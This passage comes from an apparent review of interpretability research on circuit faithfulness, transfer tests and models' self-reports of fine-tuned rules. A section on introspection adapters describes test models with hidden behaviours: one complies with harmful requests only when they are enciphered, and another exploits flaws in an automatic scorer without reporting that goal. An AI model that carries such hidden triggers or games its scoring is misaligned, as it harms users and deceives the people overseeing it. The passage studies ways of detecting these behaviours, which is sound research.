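Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one, such as "Mary" minus "John". G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with nothing working normally. To disable a connection, researchers replace its activity with activity from a slightly different prompt. For the example sentence, they replace the second "John" with a random third name, which removes the clue to the answer.

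Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0.5 with everything disabled. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.8. If it gives 4.7, its faithfulness is 1.2, because the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the full model. If it gives 0.15, its faithfulness is −0.1, which is worse than disabling everything. Faithfulness over a test set is also an average, so 0.8 may mean 0.8 on every sentence, or 1.2 on half and 0.4 on the other half.

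### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks to see whether measuring faithfulness would reveal the mixture. The tasks were addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model must track where things are. For example, an entity-binding prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with "Box D contains the". They extracted three circuits from Llama 3.1 8B, each from 600 prompts and with 5% of the model's connections, and measured their faithfulness on held-out prompts from both tasks.

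| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, although neither task's own circuit works on the other task. Almost all (98%) of the mixed circuit's connections also occur in at least one of the two separate circuits, so it isn't a new, general mechanism. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily conclude that the model adds numbers and tracks objects in the same way.

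All three circuits are the same size. The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections but does addition just as well, so the other 57% had substitutes or weren't needed.

The result depends on how a method estimates attribution. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder estimate, the pattern held for seven of nine combinations of model and task pair. It failed for addition and entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so the mixed circuit in effect covered only addition. The result also depends on the proportions of the mixture. In GPT-2 small, sentences like the one about Mary and John had to make up about 40% of a mixture before the mixed circuit handled them as well as a dedicated circuit did. Averaging can therefore merge two mechanisms or lose one of them, and high faithfulness on the whole data set doesn't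 rule out a merger.

### Transfer between variants of one task

Nobody would study addition and boxes together by accident, but a data set for a single task may contain a similar mixture. Arithmetic alone seems to involve many narrow heuristics. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the three above and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. Some variants changed the wording, some added people or objects, and some replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They extracted a circuit for each variant and ran *transfer tests*, which check whether a circuit from one group of inputs also works on another. If Cᵢ is the circuit for variant i and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j, the shortfall is

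Δ(i → j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

For example, if variant j's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on j's test set and variant i's circuit has 0.70 on the same set, the shortfall is 0.20. The transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the chance variation between samples of test prompts, which was typically about 0.06. The table counts a pair of variants once for each model in which the pair was tested.

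| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Nearly three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In entity binding, a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the position of the object in question. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found using questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

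The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Changing ordinary names to "Person X" labels, for example, caused such a failure. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because the model may use a second mechanism or the circuit for one variant may contain everything the other needs. Comparing the circuits' connections doesn't help much. The usual measure of overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

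The threshold allows for variation in the test prompts but not in the circuits themselves. A second sample of prompts from the same variant might have given a somewhat different circuit, which might have transferred better or worse.

### Grouping prompts by attribution pattern

Variants that people write can only reveal differences that somebody thought of. *Data-driven circuit discovery*, the procedure that Rai and colleagues propose, groups the prompts before it looks for circuits. Their version works as follows:

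1. Compute the attribution score of every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress each prompt's marks, of which there can be about a million, into 20 numbers.
4. Use a standard clustering program to group prompts with similar numbers.
5. Extract one circuit from each group in the usual way, and test every circuit on held-out prompts of every kind.

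The procedure reliably separated different tasks. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of name sentences and repeated lists into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. Circuits for the list groups had almost no effect on name sentences, and vice versa. When Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random, every circuit worked about equally well on all the prompts.

Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the procedure put most prompts from the two variants into different groups, although it was given the number of groups to make. The circuits for these groups divided clearly between the variants in four of the seven pairs, while random splits produced some division in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution did not consistently beat random splitting. The method seems to detect large differences in mechanism but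 miss subtle ones, though these pairs may have had no differences to detect.

A group also needs a description to be useful in a rule. We can use "the model uses this mechanism on group 3" to make predictions about a new prompt only if we can tell whether the prompt belongs to group 3. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign new prompts to groups and what to do with groups that nobody can describe.

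### Tracing one prompt at a time

Another way to avoid averaging is to trace a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model. It starts with the attention heads that directly affect the answer and works out why each of them gave a large weight to a particular token:

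1. Split the activity at the current token into the contributions of all the earlier components.
2. Split each contribution along the directions to which the head's weights respond. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate *signal*.
3. Estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight, allowing for competition from other tokens.
4. Remove signals, starting with the strongest, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the name sentences, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly.
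5. Do the same for the activity at the token that receives the attention, then repeat the whole procedure for the heads that sent the removed signals.

The removed signals and the components that sent them make up the circuit for that prompt. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 name sentences, leaving out those the model got wrong. The sentences covered 15 wordings and two orders of names. In one order, the recipient is named first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In the other, the recipient is named second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

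In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order of names, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that mostly followed the wording and largely ignored the order. In Gemma 2 2B, they did not divide cleanly by order or wording. If these clusters are separate mechanisms, the boundaries between them differ from model to model, and nobody could have predicted them from the task alone.

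In GPT-2 small, one attention head is largely responsible for moving the chosen name to the end of the sentence. It does this whether the right name comes first or second, but the signals that direct it are very different in the two cases. In "Jack and Kelly", the right name comes second, and four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that ACC++ labels "second item in a parallel pair". In "Justin and Daniel", the right name comes first, so that signal wouldn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A list of components would include this head in both cases but wouldn't show that the signals differ.

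Such labels make a circuit look like a rule, so their quality matters. Franco and colleagues adapted the fuzzing test for feature descriptions. One language model described each signal from its 40 strongest contexts, and another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 of these contexts and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong contexts. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

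The standard is lenient. A description that the judge accepted for 17 of the 20 strong contexts and 10 of the 20 random ones would have a p-value of about 0.02 before correction for multiple tests, even though it would fit half of random text. The judge's median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 small and 60% in Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. The random contexts are also easy to tell apart from the strong ones, as they are for features. The label about parallel pairs came from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and was not scored. However, the strongest contexts for that signal do fit the label, including "Y" after "X" in computer code and the "2" in "IRS-1 and IRS-2".

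### Different circuits for the same computation

Clusters of circuits are not by themselves evidence of several mechanisms, because a method can find different circuits for the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only the frequency of the words. The model sees five random words, then a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control sample that mixes the bands. Using three fresh sets of prompts for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, they found 75 circuits.

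Differences in circuit overlap and size suggest that these models have separate machinery for rare and common words, but do not establish it. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlap more than two from different bands. The difference is only 0.013 to 0.032, but it is statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words are also bigger.

Transfer tests contradict this. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five conditions, added connections from one condition's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. *Transfer efficiency* is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on that condition. In Pythia-410M, accuracy rose by an average of 43.4 percentage points on the other conditions and 45.0 on the condition itself, an efficiency of 96%. Efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across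 the five models. The paper describes the added connections as unique to one condition, but it also reports that such connections add almost nothing. Since the gains equal the whole difference in accuracy between the shared connections and the full circuits, the test probably added all of the circuit's connections outside the shared set.

Two more results suggest a shared mechanism. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal activity between prompts at the position where the model gives its answer, the output in those four models followed the prompt that supplied the activity at least 94% of the time, with little difference between prompts from the same band and prompts from different bands. In a different setting, Palit,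 Draye and colleagues likewise found that the features behind a concept such as toxicity included a shared core, while peripheral features varied from prompt to prompt (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

The circuits differ mainly because the model has spare routes. The search method removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal changes the output noticeably. If either of two routes can produce the same output, a tiny difference in the prompts decides which one the search keeps. Repeating the search confirms this. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits from the same band, yet in every model, circuits kept 99% to 102% of their original accuracy on the prompts used to find another circuit from their band.

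The average transfer efficiency hides a difference between the two directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words had an accuracy of 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words had only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the smaller circuits for common words. This is plausibly one-way transfer without a second mechanism. Circuit size can't explain the 86 one-way pairs, because Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same number of connections, but harder prompts may still require connections that easier prompts don't.

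### Whether the tests could have found a difference

A method that never detects separate mechanisms would also produce these results. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt was a cue that determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised during training.

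Seven of the ten models learned both to copy and to give memorised answers. In six of these, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged only the copying, and removing the feed-forward parts of those layers damaged only the memorised answers. Before anyone searched for circuits, these tests had shown that the two mechanisms were separate in those six models.

| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
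|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, five Pythia models | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 81% to 97% |
| Copying and memory, six small models | 0.79 | 0.21 | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the difference, but it was a large one, since one mechanism depended on attention and the other on feed-forward layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests might miss mechanisms that compete within a model trained on ordinary text.

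They also repeated the main experiment with a grammatical task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun. Transfer efficiency was again high, at 94% to 99%. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This supports their view that circuit size explains the asymmetry.

Their conclusion covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation, and only connections between whole components. These tests could miss cases where the same connection carries different information for two groups of prompts, or is used at different positions in the text. One such case is the head in GPT-2 small that receives different signals for the two orders of names. The two studies are therefore compatible, since one component can do different things and can also share a function with other components.

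### Consistency and specificity

A circuit may also work on two groups of prompts because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks that ranged from addition to school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they defined the circuit Cᵢ as the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components that occur in at least half of these circuits.

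*Consistency* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Li and Subramani measure *specificity* as how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed, on average. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. They repeated both measurements with individual neurons as the components, and with two ways of estimating attribution, EAP-IG and RelP.

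| Components | Consistency, EAP-IG | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers recur from example to example, but performance on a task drops nearly as much when another task's circuit is removed as when its own is. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were entire feed-forward layers. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

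This result is compatible with the finding that an addition circuit fails at entity binding, because the two experiments tested different things. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit and disabled everything else, while Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept everything else. Removing a feed-forward layer that both tasks need will damage both, but that layer can't perform either task alone. Researchers therefore have to keep only the circuit to show that it is enough for a second group of inputs, and remove it to show that the model depends on it there.

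Low consistency among neurons doesn't prove that each example has its own mechanism either. Li and Subramani compared which neurons recur, and the experiments on word frequency show that such a comparison can mean little. Their two attribution methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who compares two groups of inputs therefore has to use the same method for both.

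### The same mechanism at different strengths

A model can also give different answers to two prompts while using the same mechanism for both. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words from the vocabulary, describes the task. One head's output translates to "cities" for both of these prompts and to "companies" for a question about who makes a product.

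The two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads on average across 17 tasks. The criterion for including a head was generous, since one of its ten highest-scoring words had to describe the task in only 10% of the prompts. Earlier research on a different kind of task representation, called a function vector, found mostly separate heads for instructions and examples. Whether two styles share a mechanism therefore depends partly on which components a researcher counts.

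A transfer test gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average activity on one style of prompt and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Accuracy rose by a similar amount whichever style the activity came from, but not when it came from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

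The same heads were less active on prompts that the model got wrong. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model sometimes answered "The Blues Brothers" instead of "Dodge". To test whether weak activity caused such failures, Yang and colleagues strengthened it artificially, and some of the wrong answers became right. In a case like this, the rule should describe how clearly a prompt has to indicate the task before the model performs it, and it would be wrong to assign a separate mechanism to each wording.

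### Steps before claiming one mechanism or several

Taken together, these experiments suggest the following procedure:

1. **Group the inputs** by a property that might matter, such as the order of names, or by attribution pattern. Make random groups of the same sizes as well, because any split creates some differences.
2. **Extract a circuit for each group** with the same method, and keep some inputs back for testing. When measuring faithfulness, keep only the connections in the circuit. Many studies also keep every other connection that leaves the same components. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points, from about 12% to nearly 100%.
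3. **Repeat each extraction** on fresh inputs at least three times. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Connections that appear in most of the circuits are the reliable ones.
4. **Test every circuit on every group**, in both directions. Circuits from repeated extractions on the same group show how much variation is normal, and a circuit for an unrelated task shows how much any circuit would achieve.
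5. **Compare the shortfalls.** If circuits transfer both ways about as well as repeated extractions do, one mechanism is the simplest explanation at that level of detail. If they clearly fail both ways, there are probably several. If they transfer only one way, extract a larger circuit from the group whose circuit failed and test again, since the missing connections may have been just below the cut-off.

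Researchers have applied part of this procedure to the two orders of names in GPT-2 small. The traces from Franco and colleagues fall into two groups by order. Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs of name sentences on this model, including the two orders. None of the pairs transferred both ways, so at least one order's circuit doesn't work well enough on the other order. But they extracted only one circuit for each order, so this failure might be within the normal variation between extractions. The signals differ so much between the orders that two mechanisms are likely, but this is not yet established. A direct test would be to swap those signals between sentences with different orders and check whether the model still gives the right name.

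## Asking a model to state its own rules

The easiest way to get a rule from a language model is to ask for one. This requires no access to the weights, and the model answers in plain words. But the answer is hard to verify, because models can produce plausible reasons for almost any behaviour and nobody has a list of their real rules. Researchers therefore choose a rule, teach it to a model through examples without stating it, and then check whether the model can state it.

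### Instil, estimate and compare

Suppose a model chooses between flats for a fictional tenant. Each flat has a price, an amount of light and a noise level, all scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers choose weights of −100 for price, +60 for light and −20 for noise, and the tenant prefers the flat with the higher weighted sum. They use these weights to work out the tenant's choice for many pairs of flats, then *fine-tune* the model on these choices, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The examples don't include the weights.

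The model may not learn exactly these weights, so the researchers estimate what it did learn. They record its choices between new pairs of flats and fit a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of choosing flat A over flat B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃)))

Here d₁ is A's price minus B's, and d₂ and d₃ are the differences in light and noise. The fit finds the β values that make the recorded choices most probable. The ratios between these values show how the model trades one attribute for another. For example, if the model accepts a price up to 0.7 higher for one more point of light, the weight on light is 0.7 times the size of the weight on price. The researchers then rescale the β values so that the largest has an absolute value of 100.

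Finally, they start a new conversation and ask the model how heavily it weights each attribute, from −100 to 100. In a new conversation, the model can't infer its weights from its earlier choices. The results might look like this:

| Attribute | Hidden weight | Learned weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −100 | −100 | −70 |
| Light | +60 | +70 | +50 |
| Noise | −20 | −10 | −70 |

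The correlation between the hidden and learned weights is above 0.99, so the fine-tuning worked. The correlation between the learned and reported weights is 0.85, even though the report gives noise as much weight as price. Suppose flat A is cheaper than B by 0.3, noisier by 0.5 and gets the same light. The learned weights favour A by 30 − 5 = 25 points, while the reported weights favour B by 35 − 21 = 14, so anyone relying on the report would predict the wrong choice.

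### What GPT-4o could report

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers invented 100 agents who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Every decision involved five attributes with random weights. The models learned from 50 choices per agent, and the researchers used another 50 to estimate what the models had learned. For the reports, they averaged the answers to ten prompts per agent.

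| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and learned weights | .84 | .87 |
| Learned and reported weights | .54 | .50 |
| Learned and reported weights, after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| Learned weights and the untuned model's reports | .10 | −.01 |

The last row shows that common-sense preferences, and any weights in the models' original training text, explain very little of the agreement between choices and reports. Most people like cheap, bright flats, and some of this preference may survive fine-tuning. It would then influence both the choices and the reports, and the two would agree even if the model had no information about its new weights. But the untuned model has the same common-sense preferences, and its reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights.

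The fine-tuning must have changed the reports, but the comparison doesn't show how. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to make the choices may also have taught the model to give the matching report without examining its own workings.

These correlations are also modest if the goal is a usable rule. If the differences between two options are roughly normal and equally spread for each attribute, two sets of weights with correlation r pick the same option in about 1 − arccos(r)/π of cases. That is 68% for r = .54 and 77% for r = .74, compared with 50% for guessing.

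To train each model in reporting, the researchers showed it the hidden weights of 50 agents as correct answers and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They also tested the models on 100 agents who had not appeared in the fine-tuning. After training, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use the same common-sense guess, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, for both the choice and the report.

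Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, also studied preferences that nobody had instilled. They had four families of models choose between drugs, policies or software described by four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A logistic regression predicted 80.4% of held-out choices, but the attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls, since the two answers differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, and 11% of the time where one attribute clearly dominated. When the answers differed, the regression was usually the better guide. In 314 such cases, removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one the model named changed it 36% of the time.

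### A constraint that a model follows but doesn't list

Agarwal (2026) reported much less encouraging results in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 900 recipes in which a program had replaced five ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Nothing in the training mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists with none of the five rose from 4% to 90%. Agarwal also asked the model to list any ingredients that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. It named an average of 0.16 of the five banned ingredients, down from 0.48 before fine-tuning. A second version, trained by rewarding recipes without the ingredients, named an average of only 0.07.

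The fall matters less than the fact that the models that followed the rule almost never stated it. The untrained model used the banned ingredients in nearly every dish, so its 0.48 can't be a correct report of a constraint. The highest score, 0.76, came from a version that Agarwal had tried to train to avoid the ingredients only when speaking for itself. That version failed to learn the constraint and produced a list without banned ingredients for about 3% of dishes. The maximum of five is also unrealistic, since few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients.

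The likely reason is that the training suppressed the words themselves, so a model that has learned not to write "garlic" struggles to write that it avoids garlic. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model without this training included at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes, while the fine-tuned model did so for only 36%.

Agarwal concludes that the model fails only when asked to list its constraints, because its answers about what it would personally use predicted its recipes 87.8% of the time. But that figure appears to come from a different model, because 81% of the recipes in that test contained garlic, whereas about 94% of the fine-tuned model's recipes contained none of the five ingredients. The fine-tuned model's clean ingredient lists match its clean recipes, but suppressing the words for those ingredients would also produce that match.

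### Where a model stores what it has learned

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with fictional agents on open models, whose internal activity they could inspect. Qwen3 models of every size they tried, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the choices well, with a correlation of about .9 between hidden and learned weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the weights. The reports of the 4B and 8B models were negatively correlated with their learned weights, and the researchers cannot explain why.

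Even in the largest model, accurate reports came late. The training contained no examples of reporting. At an early checkpoint in one training run, the correlation between hidden and learned weights was .82, but the correlation between learned and reported weights was .25. By a later checkpoint, the two correlations were .92 and .83. A model can therefore follow a new rule for some time before it reports that rule accurately.

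To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuned changes from successive groups of layers. The later checkpoint responded to removals five or six layers earlier in the network, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. The researchers suspect that the model's existing machinery for putting information into words can use it only if it is available early enough. An experiment on the 14B model supports this. Fine-tuning all 40 of its layers did not produce accurate reports. Fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much better reports, but fine-tuning only later layers did not.

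They then compared the parts of the network that contribute to the choices with those that contribute to the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one good and one poor reporter, and scored how much every fine-tuned component contributed to each task. The similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for good reporters and 0.08 for poor ones, which suggests that accurate reports use some of the same components as the choices. Similarity can't establish that an individual model reports accurately, though, because the two groups overlap and, among the agents within one model, it was only weakly related to the quality of the reports (r = .20).

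### Why the results conflict

Model size is the best-supported explanation. Agarwal's model had 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 model of that size failed even at reporting weights. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they can't be compared with these models by size. Size isn't the whole explanation, since the 14B model improved when fine-tuning changed only its early layers.

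The length of training may also matter. Agarwal's model was trained for three passes over 900 recipes, and the largest Qwen3 model's reports were still poor well into a much longer run. Agarwal might have tested the model after its behaviour had changed but before its reports reflected the change.

Reporting weights also demands less of a model than reporting banned ingredients. The prompt already names the five attributes, so the model only has to give a number for each. To list banned ingredients, it has to recall them and produce words it has learned to avoid. Asking about each ingredient in turn ("Would you use garlic in this dish?") would remove both difficulties.

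A leading question can draw a partly correct answer from a model that was never trained on the rule. When Agarwal told the untrained model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which, it named at least one of the five for 65% of dishes. The accuracy of a model's reports also depends on how it answers. In a single run, Atkinson and colleagues let the largest Qwen3 model write out its reasoning before reporting, and its reports were fairly accurate even at the early checkpoints.

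Practice in reporting helped in one study, where 50 examples raised GPT-4o's correlation by .20, but not in Agarwal's, where 20 examples left the listing score at 0.16. However, the answers varied between agents in the 50 examples and were all the same in the 20. To separate these explanations, someone would need to train small and large models on both kinds of rule and ask about them in the same way, which nobody has done yet.

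### Models trained to explain internal activity

Other researchers train models to answer questions about internal activity directly. They hope that the *privileged access hypothesis* holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines this as the idea that a model used to interpret itself can draw on internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training different models to explain the same target, Qwen3 8B. In one task, the explainer had to predict what would happen to the target's answer if researchers replaced part of its internal activity. In another, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. The table shows how often each explainer's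 prediction was exactly right.

| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The researchers chose the questions so that about half the answers would change in the hint cases, but before training, the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. Its unprompted account of its own decisions would therefore have been of little use. Training corrected most of this error, and the model learned to explain itself better than another model did.

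That advantage may come from similarity between the models rather than from any special access a model has to itself. The older Llama 3 8B described single features of Llama 3.1 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their outputs are, than at predicting other models'.

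Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) add in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model can sometimes answer questions about its activity from the input alone. In one earlier experiment, models had to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activity, and simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. Singh and colleagues consider the controls in the GPT-4o study strong, but note that GPT-4o's reports may reflect stored knowledge about itself instead of live monitoring. Stored knowledge is good enough for someone who wants a rule, as long as it is up to date, but the early Qwen3 checkpoints show that it may be out of date.

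A separate model can also explain the target model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activity, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in words. They gave a strong language model a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. Neither tool improved its predictions, nor did sparse autoencoder features. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them, which is what a rule consists of. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

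### Average weights and exceptions

The experiments with fictional agents can't show whether models report exceptions, because the hidden rules had none. Suppose the tenant cares about light only in quiet flats. A sum of separate weights can't express this rule, so the logistic regression wouldn't capture it, and even a model that had learned it perfectly couldn't report it on the form.

Real preferences may not fit a list of weights. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers came from a single scale of value, the difference between two items' prices would equal the payment that makes swapping them fair. They conclude that no single scale can faithfully summarise the models' judgments.

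Models can report broad tendencies more easily than behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked. Two studies have tried to get models to report the conditional behaviour by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model answers questions about itself.

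Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one adapter across hundreds of models with known behaviours and then attached it to new models. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct reports on held-out behaviours rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. One test used nine models that comply with harmful requests only when the requests are in a cipher. With the adapter, and a program to summarise the answers, seven of the nine reported the harmful compliance at least once, but the reports didn't mention the cipher. Anyone who took such a report as a rule would wrongly expect the model to comply with harmful requests that aren't in a cipher. Another model had learned 52 related behaviours that all served the goal of exploiting flaws in an automatic scoring system. It reported 16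 of the behaviours but never the goal.

The adapter also produces many false reports. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested it on seven hidden behaviours, and its success rate ranged from zero to 100%. Where it failed, it described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Their method trains a new adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

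A report can identify a behaviour without stating when it occurs. One of their models switches to French when a rare marker appears in the prompt, but the description they used to score its reports says only that it replies in French instead of English. A report could match this description perfectly without mentioning the marker. Some of the descriptions that Shenoy and colleagues used for training did include a condition, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. But a high score on either test doesn't establish that a report includes the condition, which it needs in order to state a rule.

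Asking about one case at a time works better. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers trained models on thousands of questions about whether such an edit would change their behaviour. The models became much better at answering these questions, including on prompts from new sources. Training them to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. A yes-or-no question can reveal an exception that a model would not state unprompted, but someone has to think of the edit to ask about, such as renaming the parameters.

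## Testing a rule on inputs unlike those it came from

Whether a rule comes from a model's outputs, its weights or its own report, the usual test is fidelity on held-out inputs of the same kind. A high score on that test can leave the model's behaviour on other inputs almost completely open. Suppose two rules, g and h, give different outputs on a share s of familiar inputs. Their fidelities can then differ by at most s:

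|F(g) − F(h)| ≤ s

If s is 0.1%, a sample of 2,000 held-out inputs contains about two on which the rules disagree, so both rules could have a fidelity of 99.9%. If s is zero, no amount of familiar data can distinguish them. But if the rules disagree on half of the inputs in later use, one of them could be wrong half the time.

Investigators can test a rule more severely in three ways. They can build inputs on which rival rules disagree, to see which one the model follows. They can take inputs from a different source, to see whether any of the rules still holds. Or they can reword familiar inputs without changing the facts, to see whether the model responds to details that the rule leaves out.

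### Inputs on which rules disagree

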